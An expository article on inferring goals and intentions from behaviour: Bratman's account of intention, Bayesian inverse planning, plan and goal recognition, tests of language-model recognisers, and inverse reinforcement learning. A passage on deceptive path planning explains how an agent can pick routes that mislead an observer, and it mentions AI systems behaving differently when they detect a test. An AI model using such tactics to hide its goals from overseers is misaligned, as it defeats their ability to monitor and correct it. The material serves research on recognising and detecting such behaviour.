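# Predicting an agent's goals and intentions from its behaviour, and the limits of doing so

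## Goals, desires and intentions, and what an observer can see of them

Inferring an agent's goals and intentions from its behaviour means working out what it is trying to bring about and what it will do next. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a program, and so may the observer who interprets or predicts it from outside. People make such inferences all day without noticing, as when a driver guesses that the slow car ahead is looking for a parking space. Cognitive scientists model how people do this, computer scientists write programs that do it, and philosophers have long disagreed about what an intention is. They all face the difficulty that goals can't be seen and that a few movements usually fit more than one goal.

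A person stands at (0,0) on an open street grid and can move one square north, east, south or west at a time. Each step takes one unit of effort. A café is due north at (0,6), six steps away, and a library is at (4,4), eight steps away. An observer knows that the person is heading for one of the two.

The walker takes four steps north to (0,4), and each step brings both the café and the library one step closer. The fifth step can't bring the walker closer to both, because going north now leads away from the library and going east leads away from the café.

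The first four steps north are some evidence that the person is going to the café. There is only one shortest route to the café, but there are seventy to the library, and only one of those begins with four steps north. The strength of this evidence depends on how people going to the library choose among their seventy routes, which the observer cannot learn by watching the street.

### Recognising, predicting, forecasting

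A goal is a state of affairs that an agent's actions are directed at bringing about. Someone watching the walker might want to recognise the goal the walker already has, predict the walker's next action, or forecast an intention the walker has not yet formed. These three tasks are easy to confuse.

*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024), a preprint on modelling human error, tests action prediction and goal inference separately. For action prediction, models assign probabilities to people's actions and are scored on how well those probabilities fit what people did. For goal inference, a model receives only the start of a path on a grid and assigns a probability to each possible destination. The preprint has no human data for the grid test, so it supports only the distinction between the two tasks. Success at one need not carry over to the other. An observer who is certain that the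 walker wants the library still cannot tell whether the next step will be north or east, since both begin a shortest route. If a wall ran along the east side of the street as far as (0,4), an observer could predict four steps north without knowing where the walker was going.

Forecasting is a different problem. Suppose the walker left home undecided. The first four steps north suit both destinations, so the walker can wait, and chooses on reaching (0,4). Arriving there is then the decision point, the moment or interval in which an agent goes from having no settled intention on a matter to having one. An observer who names the café or the library before then is forecasting a choice, and habits, hunger and opening hours are more useful evidence than footsteps. Experimenters have tested whether people really leave such choices open or commit early to one goal.

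### What an intention adds to a desire

The undecided walker wants both a coffee and a book. These wants are desires, attitudes that count in favour of an outcome without settling what the agent will do. The walker lacks an intention, which is a commitment to a course of action that settles what the agent will do until the agent reconsiders it.

The philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention is the most important one for prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) quotes his description of intentions as "conduct-controlling pro-attitudes", where a pro-attitude is any attitude in favour of something. Even a person's strongest desire is not an intention, because it need not involve any commitment to act. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argues that people sometimes settle on one of several options that their desires and beliefs make equally attractive,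 so an observer who knew all those desires and beliefs could not have derived the choice from them. He also notes that intentions, unlike desires, should not conflict. Someone who knows there is time for only one can sanely want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, but would be making a mistake to intend both.

Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) argues that people form intentions ahead of time because they often have little time to think when the moment to act arrives, and because they need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves. An intention formed in advance helps with both because it guides later reasoning. In his example, a plan to fly home on Sunday evening raises the problem of how to get to the airport. The plan also rules out some answers. He is meeting a friend that afternoon, so he can't take the afternoon limousine and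 weighs only the cab against the bus. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, built the same idea into a design for artificial agents. Once their agent has decided to read a certain book today, it reasons about whether to borrow the book from the library or buy it, and stops assessing everything else it might do with the day.

This helps an observer. Someone who knows about the Sunday flight can tell that the traveller will soon be looking for transport, and can rule out the limousine, without knowing how he ranks cabs against buses. But an observer can know an agent's goal and still be wrong about how he will pursue it, because he may not have decided yet.

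People also tend not to reconsider their intentions, which makes prediction harder. If someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and learns on the way that a string quartet is playing too, they might reasonably switch if they thought it through again. But doing so takes time and may upset other arrangements, and the gain may not justify the time and disruption. Bratman argues that it can then be reasonable to carry on to the theatre. An observer who works out the best option afresh from the person's current desires and beliefs will wrongly predict that they will go to hear the quartet. Donald Davidson, another philosopher of action, had likened an intention to an interim report, which carries no special weight once the facts change. Bratman thinks this comparison hides the pressure to stick with an intention.

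Bratman and colleagues give their agent a mechanism that decides when an option that conflicts with its existing plans should be considered anyway. If the mechanism is too sensitive, the plans no longer save the agent any thinking, but if it isn't sensitive enough, the agent misses things that matter. Bratman thinks people mostly do this by habit, with little deliberation about whether to reconsider. Predicting what someone will do this evening therefore requires knowing both what they intended this morning and how readily new information makes them reconsider.

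Philosophers have objected to much of this. Much of the dispute reviewed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is about whether agents *ought* to keep their intentions consistent and stable, and an observer who only wants to know what agents do can ignore most of it. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe go further and deny that intending is a separate mental state. But one of Bratman's own cases does matter to an observer. A skilled player plays two video games at once, one with each hand, trying to hit a target in each. The games are hard, so playing both improves the chance of hitting one target. The player knows that the machines are linked so that hitting both is impossible. If trying to hit a target meant intending to hit it, the player would have two intentions that cannot both succeed, and would be irrational. The strategy looks sensible, so Bratman concludes that the player aims at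 each target without intending to hit it.

Hugh McCann replied that this multiplies intention-like states for no good reason. The encyclopedia describes an alternative in which the player intends both hits and other considerations can outweigh the demand for consistency. On either view, an observer sees the player make a full effort towards each of two goals, although the player has no settled plan of reaching both. Evidence that an agent's actions aim at something is therefore weaker than evidence that the agent has settled on achieving it.

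In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) studied how ordinary people distinguish another person's desires from their intentions. They propose that people look at content, reasoning and commitment. An intention is about one's own action; one can want one's husband to fetch a child from the airport but hardly intend it. Intentions typically result from reasoning that takes desires as inputs. Someone with an intention also treats the question of whether to act as settled.

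Their evidence is mostly about verbs. In sentences from a news database, what people *intended*, *planned* or *decided* referred to the agent in 98 per cent of cases, against 63 per cent for *want*, *wish* and *hope*. They also asked students to fill in missing verbs. When a sentence gave Carl a reason and then left out the verb linking him to a large charity donation, 97 per cent chose an intention verb. When the same words came with the remark that he didn't know much about charities, 43 per cent did. Commitment also had a strong effect. When a woman "____ to move to Europe" and had already given notice, 84 per cent chose an intention verb. That fell to 41 per cent when the sentence said only that the move was for "next year", and to 15 per cent when it was a childhood dream for "some day".

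Nobody can see commitment directly, so Malle and Knobe list the signs from which people infer it: early investments, such as buying a concert ticket in advance; passing up alternatives; and exposing oneself to blame, for instance by announcing the plan in public. An observer of the walker might use all of these. An overdue book under the arm or a promise to meet a friend in the reading room would be evidence of commitment, but a record of grid squares includes neither.

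These results show which cues make people credit someone with an intention. The data came from students completing English sentences in a long questionnaire, so they could not show whether people who display those cues go on to act. Malle and Knobe hold that knowing an intention allows better predictions than knowing a desire, but they offer this as speculation about what the distinction is for. They also see a trade-off that will matter for the formal methods. Knowing that Anne wants to make a lot of money is little help in predicting what she will do at tonight's party, but it helps in a great many other situations, where nobody could know her specific intentions.

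### Running the reasoning backwards

A state is the situation at a given moment, which in the street example is the walker's square, and an action is a move available in that state. A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state or step according to how good it is for the agent. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) uses a reward of −1 for every action and ends the episode at the goal, so shorter routes earn a higher total reward. The walker is likewise penalised for each step.

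The observer also needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how an agent turns its reward function into behaviour. Perfect rationality is too brittle for the purpose: a single step south would be impossible for a café-goer and impossible for a library-goer, and the calculation would collapse. The usual choice is Boltzmann rationality, under which better actions are exponentially more likely but worse ones still happen. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), a system that infers goals from descriptions in ordinary language, uses it. For an agent in state s with goal g, the probability of action a is

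P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q(s, a, g)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, b, g))

where the sum runs over every action b available in s. Q(s, a, g) is minus the total cost of reaching g if the agent starts with a and takes the shortest way from there. The parameter β says how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows the best action (or a tie among the best) takes all the probability.

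From (0,0), someone going to the café has a total cost of 6 if they start north and 8 if they start in any other direction. With β = 1, the formula gives a probability of about 71 per cent for north and about 10 per cent for each other direction. For someone going to the library, the total cost is 8 if they start north or east and 10 if they start south or west, so the probabilities are about 44 per cent each for north and east and 6 per cent each for south and west.

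These are probabilities of actions given goals. The observer wants it the other way round, and Bayes' rule does the turning:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the observer's belief before seeing anything. Once the values for all the goals are scaled to add up to 1, the left-hand side is the posterior, the observer's belief afterwards. Cognitive scientists call this procedure inverse planning because it infers a goal from a plan, whereas planning produces a plan from a goal (*Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning*, 2023). If the observer starts with even odds, the walker's steps give the following.

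| Steps so far | Position | Probability of café | Probability of library |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0,0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 north | (0,1) | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 2 north | (0,2) | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 3 north | (0,3) | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 4 north | (0,4) | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 5 north | (0,5) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 4 north, 1 east | (1,4) | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 4 north, 2 east | (2,4) | 0.07 | 0.93 |

One step east at (0,4) cancels all the evidence from the four steps north, and a second makes the library the most likely goal by a wide margin.

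The prior can matter as much as the steps. If the observer knows that the walker goes to the library four days out of five, the probability that the café is the goal is only 0.63 after four steps north, instead of 0.87. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* uses a prior that favours nearby goals, which would make the café more probable than the library before the walker had moved.

The behavioural model matters more and is easier to overlook. The formula splits a library-goer's steps evenly between north and east whenever both are equally good, but some people always walk the long straight stretch first and turn at the end. If library-goers do that as reliably as café-goers head north, the first four steps fit both goals equally well, and the correct probability at (0,4) is still 0.50. The observer's 0.87 came from an assumption about how people choose between equally good steps.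 The calculation also gives 0.87 if the walker is undecided until (0,4), because being undecided is not one of its hypotheses.

Boltzmann rationality also treats mistakes as random slips. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* claims to cover only non-systematic deviations from the best action, and *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* expects the formula to do badly with people who plan wrongly or are wrong about their own goal. A better behavioural model can replace Boltzmann rationality without changing the rest of the inference method. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assumed an agent that plans a little way ahead and replans as it goes. Their system inferred goals more accurately than older Bayesian baselines, including from paths that failed or doubled back.

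There is decent evidence that people reason roughly this way. *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) reports that such a model's inferences correlate well with human responses on grid tasks and others. This supports inverse planning as a description of how human observers reason, but it is much weaker evidence that the model's inferences are correct, since a model that agrees with people will share their errors.

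Most methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume a model of how goals produce behaviour, then work backwards from the observed behaviour to the goal. This holds whether the unknown is one item on a list of destinations or a whole reward function. The approach does not settle where the model should come from, although an observer would interpret the same footsteps differently under another model. Nor does it settle what to do when the agent's goal is not on the list, or when the agent has not yet chosen one.

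## Recognising a goal from part of a plan

Goal recognition means using some of an agent's actions to infer which of a list of candidate goals it is pursuing. Plan recognition means inferring the steps as well. For the earliest goal-recognition programs, people wrote the behavioural model by hand. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (Rosa, Honorio and colleagues, 2026) traces the traditional approach back to work by Henry Kautz and James Allen in 1986. This approach relies on a plan library, which stores known plans for each goal, and the program matches the actions it observes against those plans. A plan library for a kitchen might hold several ways of making soup, each a sequence of fetching, chopping and boiling.

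Matching works well when there are only a few ways to reach a goal and somebody knows them all. Even the walker's street would require seventy entries for the shortest routes to (4,4), plus another for every sensible detour. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka (2013), in *Towards Computational Models of Intention Detection and Intention Prediction*, add that a program of this kind can't recognise a failed attempt or a new way of doing something, though toddlers can. In an experiment they describe, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff let 18-month-olds watch an adult try and fail three times to do something with a toy, such as pull apart a small dumbbell. When the children got the toys, they completed the actions about as often as children who had watched the adult succeed.

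Ramírez and Geffner (2009), in *Plan Recognition as Planning*, replaced the plan library with a description of the world: the facts that hold at the start, and each available action's requirements, effects and cost. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a given goal, can use this description to generate plans as needed. Ramírez and Geffner (2016), in *Heuristics for Planning, Plan Recognition and Parsing*, show how to translate a plan library into such a description, even when its entries form loops, so the planner-based method also covers the cases that the library-based one handled.

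The 2009 program keeps a goal on the list only if at least one of the shortest plans for it contains the observed actions in the right order, possibly with others in between. In one example, an agent starts with a stack of six lettered blocks and will build a tower that spells *year*, *yeast* or *tray* from the top down. The observer sees the agent lift T off A, lift R off E and later pick T up from the table. The shortest plans for each word have 14 actions, but only *tray* has a 14-action plan that includes all three observed actions. The word *year* has no T, and *yeast* has it at the bottom, so an agent building either word would leave T on the table.

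This test assumes perfect rationality, so a single wasteful step can eliminate every goal on the list.

### Turning cost into belief

A year later Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, replaced the yes-or-no test with probabilities. In a slightly simplified form, the method works like this for observed actions O:

1. For each candidate goal G, find c(G), the cost of the cheapest plan for G.
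2. Find c(G, O), the cost of the cheapest plan for G that contains the observed actions in order.
3. Subtract to get the excess cost, c(G, O) − c(G). This is the effort the agent must have wasted if G is its goal.
4. Turn the excess cost into a likelihood, P(O | G) ∝ exp(−β × excess cost).
5. Multiply each goal's likelihood by its prior, and scale the results so that they add up to 1.

An ordinary planner can do the second step if the planning problem is modified. Ramírez and Geffner give every observed action an extra effect that marks it as done, but only if the previous observed action has already been marked. They then add the last action's mark to the goal, which forces the planner to include all the observed actions in order.

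Suppose the observer of the walker starts with even odds and sets β = 1. After four steps north, the walker can still reach the café in a total of 6 steps or the library in 8, the minimum for each. Both goals therefore have an excess cost of 0, and the probability of the café stays at 0.50. A fifth step north is still on a shortest route to the café, but it raises the minimum total for the library to 10 steps, an excess of 2. The likelihoods are then exp(0) = 1 for the café and exp(−2) ≈ 0.14 for the library, so the probability of the café rises to 1/1.14, or 0.88.

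The previous section gave 0.87 after only *four* steps, with the same priors and the same β. It multiplied the probabilities of the individual steps, which the cost method doesn't do. The formula that Ramírez and Geffner use gives a third answer. They compare c(G, O) with the cost of the lowest-cost plan that does *not* contain the observations, instead of the lowest-cost plan overall. A café-goer who avoids starting north has to walk 8 steps instead of 6, while a library-goer can start east without walking any further. The first step north is therefore more likely if the goal is the café than if it is the library, so the café's probability rises as soon as the walker takes that step.

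| Steps so far | Café, from excess cost | Café, from Ramírez and Geffner's formula | Café, from step-by-step probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 north | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 4 north | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| 5 north | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 4 north, 1 east | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 4 north, 2 east | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The three columns disagree most about the first four steps because there are seventy equally good routes to the library. Both cost methods look only at the best plan of each sort and ignore how many plans are equally good. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge that this is an approximation. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the observations, their formula makes fitting and not fitting equally likely, although by their own reasoning the odds should be three to one against fitting. If library-goers picked one of their seventy routes at random and never strayed,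 the right answer at (0,4) would be 0.99. A cost method is a sensible choice for an observer who has no idea how people choose between equally good plans, but its 0.50 is no more neutral than the other numbers, because it suits library-goers who always walk the straight stretch first.

Using probabilities allows the newer method to tolerate inefficient behaviour. Ramírez and Geffner illustrate this with an agent that wanders across an 11-by-11 grid towards one of six goals and never keeps to a shortest path. The 2009 test would reject all six goals. The newer method at first ranks three goals on the left and in the middle of the list highest. The top-ranked goals then change as the path bends, and by the eleventh step the agent's true goal is clearly ahead.

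### How long a goal can stay hidden

A walker who takes a shortest route can go at most four steps before the route rules out one of the two destinations. Sarah Keren, Avigdor Gal and Erez Karpas call this number worst-case distinctiveness, defined as the largest number of steps that an agent can take along an optimal route to one goal while still being on an optimal route to another. Some routes reveal the destination sooner. For example, a walker going to the library who starts by heading east reveals it with the first step.

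Worst-case distinctiveness depends only on the street and the list of goals, so an observer can calculate it before anyone sets out. An observer who controls the street can also lower it, a task Keren, Gal and Karpas call goal recognition design. Suppose the observer puts up a fence along the east side of the walker's street from (0,1) to (0,4), leaving the turning at (0,0) open. Anyone taking a shortest route to the library now has to start east, and anyone taking one to the café still has to start north. Neither trip is longer than before, but worst-case distinctiveness has dropped from 4 to 0. The first step now reveals the goal, whereas before the observer might have had to wait until the fifth.

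The guarantee holds only for agents that take an optimal route. If an agent dawdles or wants to hide its destination, its goal can stay ambiguous for longer than the guaranteed limit.

### Tests of recognisers

Ramírez and Geffner's own results look excellent, but the test conditions were favourable. In a puzzle with twenty possible words, an exact planner always ranked the true word first or joint first. Given only a tenth of the agent's actions, however, it ranked six words joint first on average and took about 20 minutes per problem. A faster, less thorough planner took under a minute, but never ranked the true word first from so few actions. In four of the six test domains, the agent followed an optimal plan generated by a planner, which is the behaviour the method assumes. The other two domains used wasteful plans. In those, the exact planner ranked the true goal first or joint first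 in 88 to 100 per cent of problems, but had only two or three goals to rank.

Many later researchers looking for faster methods used landmarks. A landmark for a goal is an action that every plan for that goal must contain. If a bridge is the only way onto an island, crossing it is a landmark for having dinner on the island. The recogniser works out each goal's landmarks in advance, scores each goal by the fraction of its landmarks observed so far, and picks the goal with the highest score. It doesn't have to plan again each time the agent moves. The method doesn't help with the walker on the open street, because the walker can go round any particular step, so neither destination has a landmark.

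In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) compared a landmark recogniser with four language models. They had reason to expect the models to do well, because a recogniser only has to judge whether a given sequence of actions makes sense, and language models tend to be better at that than at producing a valid sequence, which planning requires. Each model received a description of the available actions, the starting situation, the candidate goals and some of the agent's actions, with no worked examples. It had to score every goal, name the likeliest goal or goals, and then explain its answer. The problems came from four standard domains, including block-stacking and package delivery, and the models were given between 10 and 100 per cent of each plan.

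Gusmão and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it included the true goal. A model could score well on accuracy by listing every possible goal, so they also measured precision, which divides the credit by the number of goals listed. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Recogniser | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Accuracy with all actions | Precision with 10% of actions | Precision with all actions |
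|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 44.8 | 98.8 | 39.4 | 89.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3 | 96.9 | 27.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3 | 78.5 | 14.9 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | 44.3 | 44.8 | 16.4 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0 | 24.5 | 3.0 | 23.9 |

GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that OpenAI lets anyone download, did better than the other models, including GPT-5.4, which was OpenAI's most capable model when the tests took place. It had an early lead over the landmark method because it returned more goals, about five compared with one when given 10 per cent of the actions. Given the whole plan, the two did about equally well. In the hardest domain, GPT-5.4 failed to identify the right goal in nearly half of the problems, even when given every action.

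Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o relies on prior knowledge of these domains and fails to use new evidence. The flat accuracy supports this conclusion, but GPT-4o's precision doubled because it listed fewer goals as it was given more actions. It did not get any better at keeping the right goal on the list. The test may also have caused some of the failures. The prompt did not state that actions could be missing from the sequence, and some models responded that the listed actions were impossible. Qwen sometimes refused to answer for this reason, and often returned nothing at all. The prompt also required scores before reasons, so a model could not use its written explanation to work out the scores. Gusmão and colleagues propose reversing this order. These results are poor evidence of what language models could do with better instructions.

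In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) point out that the standard problem sets for goal recognition all come from one family of planners, which tend to find similar plans. Real agents reach the same goal in different ways. The researchers generated five different plans for each goal, hid some of the actions, and measured how many of the five versions a landmark recogniser could solve. In one block-stacking problem with half the actions hidden, it solved one of the five.

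Over the whole set, with 10 per cent of the actions visible, 57 per cent of the recogniser's picks were correct if solving one of the five versions was enough, and 13 per cent if it had to solve all five. With half the actions visible the figures were 90 and 54 per cent, and with all of them visible they were almost the same. Abdelwahed and colleagues blame planner bias for the gap. That is probably part of the cause, but a recogniser that had an independent four-in-five chance of solving each version would still solve all five only a third of the time. The five versions also differ in which actions happened to be hidden, and when only one or two actions remain, that may matter more than the plan they came from. The experiment does show that success on one plan for a goal is a poor guide to success on another.

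Separately from these tests, cognitive scientists have studied whether people recognise goals in the same way. The most famous example is *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) by Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum, which models people as using the backwards reasoning described in the previous section. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka built a model that scores movements purely by their efficiency and compared its results with the judgements of more than 140 people. Its predictions of where someone moving a shape on a screen meant to put it closely matched people's guesses, and two rival rules of thumb did much worse. The model also gave high scores to the movements that people saw as purposeful and low scores to those they saw as aimless.

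### When the assumptions fail

The method of the last few pages cannot judge whether a movement is purposeful at all. Its last step scales the probabilities to add up to 1, so some goal on the list always comes out ahead. Suppose the walker is going to a cinema at (0,12), which the observer hasn't thought of. At (0,6) the walker has an excess cost of 0 for the café and 4 for the library, so the probability of the café is 0.98. The walker then passes the café door and keeps going north. Every further step adds 2 to both excess costs, so the difference between them stays at 4 and the observer remains 98 per cent sure of the café, even as the walker gets further away from it.

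Scaling discards the information needed to spot the mistake. By (0,9), even the café has an excess cost of 6, as much as the whole trip should have taken. An observer who checks whether the *best* candidate still explains the behaviour will notice that something is wrong, although this check won't reveal the cinema. Shamir, Elhadad and colleagues (2025), in *Online Dynamic Goal Recognition in Gym Environments*, work on recognisers that can accept a new list of goals without retraining from scratch. That helps when the possible goals change, but somebody still has to supply the new list before the agent acts.

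Some behaviour doesn't aim at an end state. Bonchek-Dokow and Kaminka give the examples of a dancer, whose goal is the movement itself, and of someone following another person at a fixed distance. Their method can't recognise either goal. A list of destinations wouldn't help an observer recognise the follower's goal either, because the follower may pass through all of them.

An observer must also know how much the agent minds each action. If a library-goer is happy to walk two extra steps to stay on a shady street, they lose nothing by taking the fifth step north, but the observer will still give the café a probability of 0.88. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues (2025) include this problem in their experiments in *Probabilistic Active Goal Recognition* by giving each agent a private map of how much it minds crossing each place. The agent follows the best route on its own map, which can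 look careless to an observer who doesn't have the map. The observer could try to learn these preferences from the agent's earlier behaviour, as the next section discusses.

The parameter β is meant to allow for careless agents, but the observer has to choose its value. With β = 0.1, the fifth step north raises the probability of the café only from 0.50 to 0.55. With β = 3, the same step raises it above 0.99. An observer who overestimates the agent's reliability will read too much into a slip, and one who underestimates it will give too little weight to good evidence.

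Actions unrelated to the goal cause less trouble, provided the recogniser allows for some. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026) consider a cook who picks up an onion, chops it, picks up a plate for no obvious reason and returns to the soup. An earlier recogniser, which broke each task into smaller ones and required every action to fit, would rule out soup because of the plate. Theirs gives picking up the plate a small probability, so soup remains a possible goal. They argue that a probabilistic method gets gradually worse as behaviour departs from its assumptions, whereas a strict one fails outright. This is right about random departures, but less reassuring about agents that repeat the same mistake because of a false belief or a bias, since repeated mistakes can add up to strong evidence for the wrong goal.

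The calculation also treats all the observed actions as serving one goal. If a walker gives up on the café and turns towards the library, the earlier steps still count against the library as the goal, even though they made sense when the walker took them. A later section discusses this problem.

### Agents that help or mislead

Everything so far has assumed that the agent acts as it would if nobody were watching, a setting researchers call keyhole recognition. Agents that know about the observer may want to make their goals easier or harder to recognise.

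How clearly an agent can signal its goal depends partly on where the goal is. An agent heading for the library that wants to help the observer should start by going east. This is still a shortest route, and under the excess-cost method it raises the observer's probability for the library from 0.50 to 0.88 after one step. An agent heading for the café has no route that favours the café before the fifth step, because going west or south wastes the same number of steps for both destinations.

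Roboticists call behaviour *legible* if it reveals its goal early. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes work by Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, who made a robot arm take a longer path than a direct reach, curving away from the objects it was not going to pick up. In a later study, people had to respond to the goal they thought the robot had. Legible movements made the collaboration more fluent, and people preferred them to the most efficient movements, which are predictable to someone who already knows the goal but may leave anyone else unsure what it is.

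Persiani and Hellström extend the idea from arm movements to plans in general. For each plan that achieves the robot's true goal, their planner estimates what an observer using a cost-based recogniser would believe after each step. It then selects the plan that brings the observer closest to certainty about the right goal, and it can give extra weight to the early steps. The robot therefore needs a model of how the observer models the robot. If that model is wrong, a plan chosen for its clarity may confuse people. In their tests, more legible plans were generally less efficient, by amounts that varied between domains, and the planner needed an explicit penalty to prevent it from adding absurd detours for the sake of clarity.

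An agent that wants to mislead can use the same methods. In deceptive path planning, the agent chooses a route for the false belief it will produce, or for how long it will keep the observer uncertain. A secretive library-goer can walk four steps north without any detour. An observer using excess costs will still put the café at 0.50, while one using step-by-step probabilities will already be 87 per cent sure of it. If the library-goer continues to (0,5), which adds two steps to the route, even the excess-cost observer puts the café at 0.88. That probability falls to 0.50 after one step east and to 0.12 after another, but an observer who had to act on the first five steps will already have acted on the wrong belief.

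Persiani and Hellström also mention planners by Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati that can make a plan clearer or more obscure to an observer, and a later version that handles a friendly and a hostile observer at the same time.

An observer who suspects deception can allow for it by giving the evidence less weight. Suppose half of all library-goers feint, walking as far as (0,5) as readily as café-goers do. Five steps north then raise the probability of the café to only 0.64 instead of 0.88. The observer is harder to fool but also learns less from honest café-goers. How much to discount the evidence depends on how common deception is, which the observer cannot determine from one walker's footsteps. Observers face the same problem with AI systems that behave differently when they detect a test, which a later section discusses.

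### Observers that act

An observer who can't trust or can't see enough of the agent's movements may be able to look for better evidence. Zhang, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues call this active goal recognition. They begin with an observer who may place one sensor. A spot the agent will almost certainly pass is a bad choice if it lies on the way to every goal. On the walker's street, a camera at (0,5) is much better than one at (0,1), because people taking a shortest route to the café always pass (0,5) and people taking one to the library never do. If the camera detects nobody by the time a café-goer should have passed, the library becomes more likely. But the observer learns nothing until the fifth step.

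In their experiments the observer moves as well. It keeps a probability for every combination of the agent's goal and position, and updates all of them after each look, even if it doesn't see the agent. To decide where to go next, it simulates possible moves and prefers those that should concentrate its belief on one goal. It does this by trying to increase the sum of the squared probabilities of the goals, which is 0.50 for two equally likely goals and about 0.79 when one of them has reached 0.88. This measure rewards certainty, and it rewards accuracy only to the extent that the observer's model of the agent is good, so an observer with a bad model may make many moves that only increase its confidence in the wrong goal.

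Zhang and colleagues tested this on grids with obstacles, three candidate goals and an observer that could see only a small area in front of it. A trial counted as a success if the observer gave the true goal a probability above one half by the time the agent arrived there. On large grids, with the observer starting three squares from the agent, an observer that moved at random succeeded in 28 per cent of trials, one that searched for the agent and followed it in 54 per cent, and the simulating observer in 86 per cent. When the observer started ten squares away, the rates fell to 12, 16 and 30 per cent. A simpler observer, which kept the same probabilities but always headed for the agent's most likely position, succeeded in 60 per cent. The simulations ran only about four steps ahead on large grids, too few to reach an agent ten squares away.

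Much of the gain came from better inference rather than better movement. Given the same observations, Zhang and colleagues' method outperformed a standard passive recogniser in every setting, mainly because the passive one ignored the places where the observer had looked and found nothing.

The agents in these experiments never notice the observer, however close it comes. A person who saw someone following them might take a different route, so moving closer for a better view gives the agent a chance to start hiding its goal.

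## Inferring a reward function from past choices

The methods in the last section need a list of goals and a penalty for each action. An observer who has neither can try to infer both from the agent's past behaviour, by looking for a reward function that would make the behaviour sensible. This is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) because it reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a reward function and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible.

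Behaviour cloning is simpler than inferring a reward function. An observer records what the walker does on each square and expects the same again. This works until something changes. If a fence goes up just north of (0,3), the observer will still expect the walker to go north there, and will have no record for the squares to either side, which the walker never used. An observer who knows that the walker wants to reach the café and dislikes extra steps can calculate the detour. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from finance. A government considering a tax on trades wants to know how investors would behave under it. It can't predict this from past trades alone, because investors made them without the tax, but knowing what the investors want would help.

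The prediction is only as good as the reward function behind it. Suppose each step lowers the walker's reward by 1, and the walker goes to the café every day. The walker might value the coffee at 10, or might not care about coffee and value the company there at 10. If the café stops serving coffee and the library starts, the walker has a reason to switch to the library in the first case but not in the second.

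| Situation | What is worth 10 | Value of going to the café | Value of going to the library | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | Coffee | 10 − 6 = 4 | −8 | Café |
| Today | Company | 10 − 6 = 4 | −8 | Café |
| Coffee moves to the library | Coffee | −6 | 10 − 8 = 2 | Library |
| Coffee moves to the library | Company | 10 − 6 = 4 | −8 | Café |

A year of watching the walker go to the café would not tell the observer which of the two rewards is right.

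### From behaviour to a reward

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Their observer knows the environment's states, the available actions, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The observer also knows the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each step it has to wait. Given an optimal policy, the observer has to find the reward functions that would make it optimal.

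Let C be the value to the walker of reaching the café and L the value of reaching the library, with no discounting. From home, going to the café is worth C − 6, going to the library is worth L − 8, and staying is worth 0. If a perfectly rational walker goes to the café, C must be at least 6 and L at most C + 2. On another day, the same walker starts from (4,2), two steps from the library and eight from the café, and goes to the library. L must therefore also be at least C − 6. Several pairs of values for C and L satisfy all these conditions, including 10 and 10, 10 and 5, and 100 and 95.

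For environments in general, where each state s has its own reward R(s), the condition is

P_π V ≥ P_a V for every action a, where V = (I − γP_π)⁻¹ R

P_a is a table of the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under action a, and P_π is the same table for the actions the policy chooses. I is the identity matrix, and V lists the total discounted reward the agent expects from each state under the policy. The condition is that in every state, the agent's own action leads on average to a situation at least as good as any other action would. V is R multiplied by a fixed matrix, so each condition is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, as it was for C and L.

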